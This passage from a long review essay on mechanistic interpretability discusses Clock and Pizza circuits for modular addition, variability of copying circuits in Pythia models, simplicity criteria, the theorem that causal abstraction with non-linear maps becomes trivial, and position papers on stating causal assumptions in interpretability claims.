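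Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a score of slightly changing a's embedding with the effect of slightly changing b's. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the effects match. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance comes from the scores of the correct answers:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) ÷ (spread among all pairs)

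It is low when the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts.

They also isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with each formula. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. If they had tested only the Clock formula, it could have seemed a good fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes the same point with artificial data, in which the terms of either formula explain 81% of the variation in scores generated from the other. The paper therefore fits the Clock terms first and measures how much the Pizza terms add. They add 0.19 to the fraction of variance explained for artificial Pizza scores, but at most 0.0012 for the trained networks in that study. Those networks also have a Clock-like distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990.

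Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention mostly became Pizzas and those with strong attention mostly became Clocks, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. This is good evidence that the measurements reflect something real about how the networks compute.

However, these tests only distinguish between two known candidates and cannot show that either is correct. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged their numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. They also suspect some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

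### Two algorithms or one?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) challenges the distinction between the two methods by describing both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from partial information. A group of neurons that share a circle narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates. In one Pizza network, a group's candidates are about four apart. Other groups have different spacings, and the correct sum is the candidate the groups have in common.

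Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. They examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention. If attention added the angles, as the Clock account claims, these values should lie on a circle. In a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the values instead filled a disc, as they do in a Pizza network. The neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which was supposed to distinguish Pizza networks. Across hundreds of networks of each type, the inputs that most activated each neuron had very similar distributions.

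This is strong evidence against the textbook Clock as a description of these networks, but it does not show that the two types are the same. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two types differ by only 0.03 in which inputs excite their neurons, but by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, compared with 1.35 between the two most dissimilar designs in the study. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the attention networks are very close "under all metrics", which their table contradicts. They also report that some neurons in the networks with trained attention receive a term that depends on the sum of the inputs, so attention performs a little of the multiplication. Finally, they group networks by design, although those with trained attention vary widely on the 2023 measures, so an average could combine quite different cases.

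Their unifying description is also very general. They propose that every network approximates one map, which takes a pair of angles to the angle of the sum. This almost restates the task in terms of circles. A network could add without using circles, so the description has some content, but it leaves out how a network combines the inputs, which the Clock and Pizza accounts do describe. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still presents Clock and Pizza as two algorithms and mentions the unifying account alongside them. The unifying account and the two-algorithm account can both be true at different levels of detail. The realist can accept this, but "one real mechanism" then means one mechanism at a stated level of detail.

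Larger models can also use one mechanism for tasks that look separate. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues showing that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and days of the week.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, examines the second prediction, that different circuits may compute the same thing. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Running ACDC three times for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

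The circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that appeared for only one band helped that band more than the others. They started with the edges common to all five bands, added one band's own edges, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. In a similar experiment on subject–verb agreement, the corresponding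 range was 94% to 99%.

The strict core, made of edges found in all five conditions, was a poor guide to what the circuits had in common. In the largest model, it kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three conditions, recovered at least 99% of the accuracy the strict core had lost in every model above 70 million parameters. The few edges common to all 20 low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 also form a strict core, so they may be a poor guide to what those circuits share. But pairs of the GPT-2 circuits overlapped much less than pairs of circuits from the five conditions, so a looser core might not work better for them.

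The strict core contained most of a known copying mechanism. One kind of attention head records, at each word, which word came before it. Another, called an induction head, uses those records to find what followed the same sequence earlier. All 25 heads with the typical induction pattern in the largest model belong to the core. This supports the case for one mechanism more strongly than overlap figures could, because it shows what the shared parts do.

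Other tests swapped activations between prompts from different bands, replacing the whole residual stream at the last word and checking whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. At the best layer, the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. But the best layer was usually near the end of the model, where the stream may already hold the answer. The test therefore shows that the models store the result in the same form for rare and common words, but it is much weaker evidence that they reach it by the same steps.

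To check whether the method could miss a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the network to copy from the prompt, and another required it to use a memorised table. In six networks, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between runs, while edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the rules call for different answers. This control does not test whether it can detect two routes to the same answer, which is harder.

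The scoring method also affects how faithful a circuit appears. Many studies use what Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. For the strict core, the source-level score was higher than the edge-level score by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look faithful, because it keeps connections that the circuit's description leaves out.

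The study's title claims more than its results establish. Circuits can vary because the search is unstable, because several small circuits are equally good extracts of one computation, or because the model has several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence directly supports the first two explanations and leaves the third open. They advise against treating any single circuit as the unique mechanism. Each circuit also kept a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, on its own band. The advantage vanished when they ablated with zeros instead, but zero ablation left the larger models near chance, with little room for an advantage to appear.

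### Fewer candidates by design

Some researchers try to reduce the number of possible explanations from the start, instead of searching for better circuits. For example, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's full set of weights into components that are trained to add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed for any one input. Together these conditions are meant to give the shortest description of what the network does across its inputs.

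The components have to add up to the whole network, so the method cannot leave out parts that don't fit, as a circuit search can. It recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and handled slightly larger networks, though these were still far smaller than GPT-2. The conditions can also conflict, since using fewer components may make each one more complex. When they do, the answer depends partly on how the researcher weighs them.

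The other approach trains a network that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training. On simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance. People could trace these circuits connection by connection. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult.

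Smaller circuits allow fewer rival interpretations, but in small networks sparse training was only weakly associated with having a unique explanation. Studying a sparse model also may not reveal the mechanism in an existing model, which is what realists want to find, because the sparse model may have learned to do the task another way.

### Can simplicity choose between rivals?

Both approaches assume that the simpler explanation is more likely to be the real one. Méloux and colleagues reject this as a general solution. They question whether a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

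One problem with choosing the simplest explanation is that simplicity depends on the language of the explanation. The exclusion formula for XOR, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), uses four operations, while the two-case formula, (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), uses five. If "and not" counts as a single operation, both use three, so simplicity no longer favours either formula, even though the network hasn't changed.

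The Clock and the Pizza show the same problem in trained networks. The Clock formula is simpler to write because it lacks the Pizza formula's extra factor. A researcher who preferred it for that reason would have been wrong about the constant-attention network, where the Pizza formula fits far better. The Pizza method is easier for that network to implement because its neurons produce absolute values more readily than products. A realist could reply that simplicity should be measured in the network's own operations, which is roughly what parameter decomposition attempts.

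Minimum description length, the principle behind that method, also gives a rule for trading simplicity against accuracy. The best explanation is the one with the smallest total of the bits needed to state it and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. For the IOI circuits in GPT-2, specifying three edges out of about 32,500 takes about 42 bits. The three-edge circuit gets 13.3% of sentences wrong, and recording which ones takes about 0.57 bits per sentence. Specifying circuit A's 1,158 edges takes about 7,200 bits, but it makes no mistakes. The preferred explanation of the same model therefore depends on the size of the test set. It is the three-edge circuit for up to about 12,700 sentences and circuit A for more.

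Circuits A and B are both perfectly accurate, but the rule always selects A because it has 131 fewer edges. That is a weak reason to call A the real mechanism, since another run of the same search might find a smaller circuit.

Simplicity is more useful for choosing between explanations once stricter tests have ruled out most of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing these tests from causal abstraction. In its full form, causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Neither GPT-2 circuit meets that standard, because neither explains why the model fails without the other circuit.

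## The argument that any network can be read as running any algorithm

Causal abstraction is the strictest test a realist can appeal to. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that almost any explanation can pass it if researchers may use any alignment map. Philosophers had already debated a similar question, whether a rock can be read as running any computation.

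### The rock that runs every program

Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that this threatens to make computational theories of the mind trivial. The argument relies on the simple mapping account of computation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. On this account, a system runs a program if someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the physical states follow one another as the program requires.

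A turnstile program starts locked, unlocks after a coin and locks again after a push. A rock in the sun warms from 15 to 16 to 17 degrees. If we pair 15 with "locked", 16 with "unlocked" and 17 with "locked", the rock has run the program. With a different pairing, it would run any other three-step program. Rocks would then have minds if running the right program were enough to have one.

Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails. The usual reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. Without a coin the turnstile would have stayed locked, but the rock would have reached 16 degrees anyway. Chalmers also requires the program's state to have several parts, each with its own counterpart in the physical system. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who have defended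 the computational view of the mind, generally by adding constraints of this kind.

Causal abstraction has the counterfactual requirement built in, so it might seem safe from the problem.

### Causal abstraction in a small network

Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention overrides some of the rules, for example by fixing a variable at 0. Call the network L and the algorithm H. A function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

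τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. H is a constructive abstraction of L if τ also works variable by variable, meaning that the network's neurons fall into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftover neurons, and each variable depends only on its own group.

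The following example is adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task, called hierarchical equality, is to say whether two pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. The algorithm uses XNOR gates, which return 1 when their two inputs are equal:

- B1 = XNOR(a1, a2)
- B2 = XNOR(a3, a4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

The network's first layer has four neurons, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

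- h1 = ReLU(a1 − a2) and h2 = ReLU(a2 − a1)
- h3 = ReLU(a3 − a4) and h4 = ReLU(a4 − a3)

Write d1 for h1 + h2 and d2 for h3 + h4. The later layers compute

y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99 d1 − 0.99 d2)

The alignment map assigns h1 and h2 to B1, h3 and h4 to B2, and y to C. It reads B1 as 1 if h1 = h2, B2 as 1 if h3 = h4, and C as 1 if y = 0. In this swap test, h3 and h4 take their values from the second input:

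| | a1 a2 a3 a4 | h1 h2 | h3 h4 | B1 | B2 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Second input | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First input after the swap | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Both inputs give the answer 0, but the algorithm predicts that the swap will give 1, and it does. All the other swaps match too, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. Formally, let x be the first input, s the second, and g the group of neurons that holds a variable V. The accuracy is the probability, over the chosen inputs and variables, that

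network(x, with g taken from s) = algorithm(x, with V taken from s)

If x and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy. The test also reveals nothing about the mechanism unless the algorithm has intermediate variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that a table of a network's inputs and outputs is already a two-variable causal abstraction of the network.

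Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore let researchers use a reversible function φ to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates before grouping them. The researcher then replaces the values of some coordinates and applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, earlier work could not match the XNOR circuit to groups of neurons, but found a match after rotating a layer's coordinates. Whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on which functions φ researchers allow.

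### When the map does the work

A second circuit shows why this choice matters. It computes D1 = XNOR(a1, a2) but also computes the final answer, D2, directly from all four bits. It outputs a copy of D2, and D1 affects nothing.

The re-encoding B1 = D1, B2 = XNOR(D1, D2) is reversible, and with it the circuit passes every swap test for the two-step algorithm. But to set B1 to 1, a researcher has to fix D1 at 1 and also replace D2 with a test of whether a3 and a4 match. D1 has no effect on the answer in the undisturbed circuit, so B1 influences the answer only because the re-encoding rewrites D2 whenever B1 changes.

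### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in nearly any network. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network for which these assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Every layer preserves the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
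3. Every layer can reach every output, so for each possible answer there is some set of activations from which the later layers give it.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if the numbers have unlimited precision. In their small trained network, 1.28 million random inputs also all produced different activations. The third assumption can fail in language models, which may have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems uncommon.

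The theorem covers only algorithms that are deterministic and free of loops and that give the same answers as the network on every input. These include both formulas for XOR, as well as algorithms with intermediate steps that play no part in how the network normally works. The theorem considers only interventions that use activations the network can produce from some input, possibly after earlier swaps, as in the usual experiments.

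The proof builds φ one layer at a time:

1. **Code the inputs.** The activations that can occur in a layer form a numbered list, while a single coordinate can take any real value, and there are more real numbers than any such list can hold. So φ can give each set of activations a code in which every coordinate, on its own, identifies the whole set and therefore the input.
2. **Mix two codes.** A swap takes some coordinates from one input's code and the rest from another's. This mixture never occurs without a swap in that layer, so the inverse of φ can send it to any activations not already in use.
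3. **Look up the answer.** The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The inverse of φ sends the mixture to activations from which the later layers give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and because the network is continuous there are always enough spare ones.

Suppose the code for one IOI sentence is 17 in every coordinate and the code for another is 42. After a swap, the map receives a mixture of 42s and 17s. It looks up the algorithm's answer for this combination, "John", and outputs activations that make the network produce "John". The map therefore contains the whole algorithm as a lookup table. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

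Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Requiring the right counterfactuals excludes Putnam's rock, but it doesn't exclude this case, because the mapping itself produces them. The theorem also affects claims about what a network represents. If activations represent "these two shapes match" because they play that variable's causal role, and a suitable map can give them almost any role, then they can represent almost anything.

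### What the trained maps could do

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained re-encodings on example swaps, leaving the networks' own weights unchanged, and measured how accurate the re-encodings were on new swaps. They compared no re-encoding, linear re-encodings (essentially rotations), and non-linear ones made from small reversible neural networks.

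The first experiment used a three-layer network that solved hierarchical equality almost perfectly. With linear maps, the scores for two sensible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer encoded the algorithms' variables there. But non-linear maps gave close to perfect scores in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

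A third algorithm, which carries a full copy of the first object forward, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly but could not get above 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit the full set. The maps were hard to learn mainly for this algorithm, although Geiger, Harding and Icard describe them as strikingly hard to learn in general.

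Another experiment started from networks whose algorithm was known. Let p, q and r each record whether a pair of objects matches. The formulas (p AND q) OR (q AND r) and q AND (p OR r) always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each formula, then tested both formulas on both networks. These are the approximate scores in the second layer:

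| Formula the network learned | Linear map, first formula | Linear map, second formula | Non-linear map, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | 100% | 75% | close to 100% |
| q AND (p OR r) | 65% | 100% | close to 100% |

Linear maps identified the right formula and non-linear maps did not. But the training had placed the variables in particular neurons, where a linear map could easily recover them. Ordinary training might not put them there.

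The language-model experiments used four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and a simple algorithm for IOI. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps scored 100% on all four models when their weights were random. The maps did less well on the two smallest models after training, perhaps because those models' activations had become harder to tell apart.

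In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

The theorem doesn't cover the random models, since they fail its fifth assumption. By the full definition, the algorithm isn't an abstraction of them, because they give wrong answers when nobody intervenes. The score didn't reflect this because it counted only runs with swaps, in which the map could correct the output. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside the score would expose these cases, but it would not help with a trained network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

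### Is this overfitting?

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, since it stores a separate answer for every combination of inputs. But they acknowledge that their trained maps generalised to unseen test data, so those maps cannot simply have memorised the training swaps.

The test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to train the map and another to test it, they could no longer find a successful map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well. The paper's main discussion mentions only the failure, but the contrast between the models is more informative. The random model's map worked only for familiar names, while training had given the other model a way of handling names that carried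 over to new ones.

"Overfitting" describes the random model's map fairly well if it means dependence on a particular set of names. The underlying problem is that the map may do the computation instead of the network, which the term doesn't capture. If a map had learned IOI completely, it would work on every new name, but we would still learn little about the model from its success. Testing a proposed mechanism on new inputs is therefore a good way to find evidence against it, but a weaker way to support it.

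### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to allow only linear re-encodings. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) searches for variables with a linear map, and Sun and Toneva include linear maps of limited size in their definition of a representation. The theorem no longer applies under this restriction, because its lookup table is far from linear. The restriction also excludes the re-encoding that gave the dead-end variable D1 an effect, since XNOR(D1, D2) is not a linear function of D1 and D2.

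The reply assumes that networks store the relevant variables along straight directions in their activations. Researchers can check this in particular cases, and it is sometimes false. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position in the sequence. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This gives the assumption only limited support, because most searches use linear maps and would miss such a variable.

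A non-linear map could find these variables, but its success might then come from the map itself, which is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. They lean towards linear encoding because the linear scores followed Pythia's own progress, but say they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Even with simple maps, several explanations can fit, as the counts in toy XOR networks showed.

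*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes a less restrictive approach, replacing the assumption of linearity with the assumption that a given division of a network's coordinates into blocks is right. It works out the largest class of re-encodings that preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks.

### Charging for complexity

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. Philosophers have also made a similar reply. The online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that the older thought experiments fail on grounds of computational complexity.

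The assumption is that a map can be simpler when the network itself carries out more of the algorithm. The Pythia results fit this, since the IOI algorithm needed a deep map before training and a shallow one afterwards. The networks trained on known formulas test the assumption more directly. A linear map was enough for the formula each network had learned, while the other formula needed a non-linear map to reach a similar score. On Pythia, Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so the drop in map complexity doesn't show that this algorithm fits better than a rival.

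No experiment can show how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, so researchers have to judge whether a two-layer map that scores 100% is better evidence than a linear map that scores 90%. They had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activations. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and choosing the shortest total description. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved. Comparing each score with the same map's score on a random network gives a useful baseline, but it doesn't settle how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

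### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any re-encoding at all makes the two match. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a method of control, because it shows how to make the network respond as the algorithm would. They find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could provide for a fixed behaviour in one system at one time.

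But Geiger, Harding and Icard deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. People usually want to know how a system will behave on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can say whether both pairs match or neither does. If the child is using the XNOR algorithm, they should also manage with arrows once they can tell up from down. An explanation that uses variables "native to how the system works" should support such predictions, while an artificial one probably won't. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task.

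This reply assumes that the network will process new inputs through the same variables as old ones. Researchers can check this for any given set of new inputs, as the test with new names did, but not for every input the network might receive. They also have to fit the map on some inputs and test it unchanged on the rest. Otherwise the requirement rules nothing out, since the map in the proof already covers every possible input.

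Prediction therefore gives a good reason to reject the IOI map for the random model. It is less useful for choosing between two algorithms in a trained network. As with the XOR formulas, only interventions can separate the two formulas for p, q and r, but with non-linear maps both formulas predicted the results of new interventions almost perfectly.

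## The view that evidence supports only a class of explanations

When two formulas pass the same swap tests, as those for p, q and r did, a realist would look for a stricter test. Another response is to report both formulas as explanations the evidence leaves open, and ask what holds under both.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend this response in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They want researchers who make an interpretability claim to state the quantity it is about (the estimand), the interventions they may use to estimate it, and the class of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. One estimand is how well a classifier can predict refusals from a given layer. Another is how much refusals change if we overwrite that layer. Researchers often measure the first and then write as if they had measured the second.

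The class of explanations that the evidence supports depends on the tools used to gather it. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can distinguish two explanations that both fit the earlier evidence. On this view, the evidence determines some of a model's structure and leaves the rest open, and a researcher does not need to assume that there is one privileged description.

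An estimand is identifiable up to a class if it has the same value for every explanation in the class and different values for different classes. We can therefore answer some questions about a model without knowing which mechanism it uses. For example, if a model computes XOR, its outputs alone are enough to identify its answer on the input (1, 1), but not the effect of switching off an intermediate step.

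### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues decide what evidence a claim needs by using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their running example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

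| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
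| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

If h is the activations and y is the output, the association question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). The intervention question concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h′ instead of waiting for runs in which they happen to have that value. The two questions can have different answers. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words and change h, but trigger refusal by another route. A classifier could then predict refusal from h very well, although overwriting h would not affect refusal.

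The counterfactual question is what would have happened in one observed run if something had been different. Pearl's method is to infer the other factors that shaped the run, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the second step, and that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable.

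This view seems too pessimistic for questions about activations. In medicine, nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, so the effect of the treatment on that patient has to be inferred. But a researcher who has a model's weights, the prompt and the random draws used to pick each token can rerun exactly the same case with one activation changed, and see the effect without having to infer anything.

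The difficulty returns with questions about concepts. A question such as "Would the model have refused if it had classified the request as harmful?" could correspond to many different changes in activations, which may not all have the same effect. Choosing between them requires an alignment map, so any ambiguity in the map carries over to the answer. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version describes counterfactuals differently, as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. Making such predictions is a separate problem, since knowing what would have happened on one prompt does not show what will happen on another.

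Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the effect, as with GPT-2's Name Mover heads and their backups. Mueller adds that dependence in neural networks is often not transitive, so A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. A researcher who assembles a circuit from tests of neighbouring parts may therefore include a path whose first part has no effect on its last.

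### How much precision a task needs

Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations, as autoencoders show. An autoencoder with encoder r and decoder q reconstructs an input x as q(r(x)). For any reversible function a, applying the inverse of a after the encoder and a itself before the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because the two cancel. Reconstruction error alone cannot show whether one feature stands for speech and another for music, or whether each is a blend of both. The sparsity penalty in an SAE rules out many blends, but several sparse solutions can remain.

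More varied data can narrow the class. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them. They also note that the model may not use a feature even if it is uniquely recovered. Checking whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

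Not every task needs a unique set of features. Joshi and colleagues propose these minimum requirements:

| Task | Class that is narrow enough | What may stay mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two groups | Affine | All the features, through any reversible linear map plus a shift |
| Steering | Blockwise | Features within the group that belongs to one concept |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | Nothing, though order and scale may differ |

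The first row follows from a short calculation. Suppose one researcher's classifier scores activations with w · h, and another researcher uses the features h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix. The weights w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w then give the same score plus a constant, which can be removed by changing the threshold. Both researchers can therefore separate the inputs equally well, even if every feature in one set is a mixture of features in the other.

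Steering, which pushes a model's behaviour in one direction, may only require knowing the region of activation space that belongs to the concept. Editing a single fact requires more, because changing a mixed feature would also alter other facts. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, the SAEs agreed on a plane but not on the 20 features in it. By the table's standard, knowing the plane might be enough to steer within it, but not to edit one of the 20 features.

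The table is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues report no experiments that test its last two rows. They also leave open which class is the weakest that is enough for reliable steering or editing.

### Do papers claim more than they show?

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They assigned each claim a level for its method and a level for its wording. They classed "correlates with" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording at a higher level than their method. The gap was usually one level, as when a paper calls the result of activation patching "the circuit", but in 23 claims it was two. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

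The exact figure is not very reliable. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original labelling with human oversight, and the fact-checking covered 43 of the claims. When seven language models repeated the exercise with identical instructions, they found gaps in 34% to 66% of claims. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% this time. Treating 12 claims as harmless because their gap rested only on conventional phrases reduced the original figure to 47%.

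A more basic problem is that Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim in their labelling instructions but as a claim of association in their checklist for researchers. If a paper trains a classifier on a layer's activations and says that the layer "encodes" sentiment, it has a two-level gap under the audit but no problem under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues say the audit measures how readers might misread a claim, not whether the finding is true. Several groups have independently replicated the results of one paper whose wording showed such gaps.

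Lin and Liu (2026) propose a remedy in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They borrow it from econometrics, where readers expect a paper that claims a causal effect to state the assumptions behind it. They ask interpretability papers to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
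3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain what happens to the conclusions if the key assumptions are false.

For the IOI circuit, Lin and Liu want the paper to state its assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the logit gap captures the behaviour. A high faithfulness score does not establish any of these. It measures what changed under an intervention, but does not explain why that change is evidence for this mechanism in particular.

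One coder checked ten well-known papers for this kind of disclosure. None had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three partly did so.

Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such section. But they read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not tell whether the main text had one. They also often disagreed about what counted as disclosure. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

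The smaller audit is also unfair to the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, and their own knockout tests showed that the circuit is incomplete. Yet the audit records no test that could have counted against the paper's assumptions, and Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues did run relevant tests, but they did not state plainly that their causal claim depends on completeness. Such a statement would have made the tests' relevance obvious.

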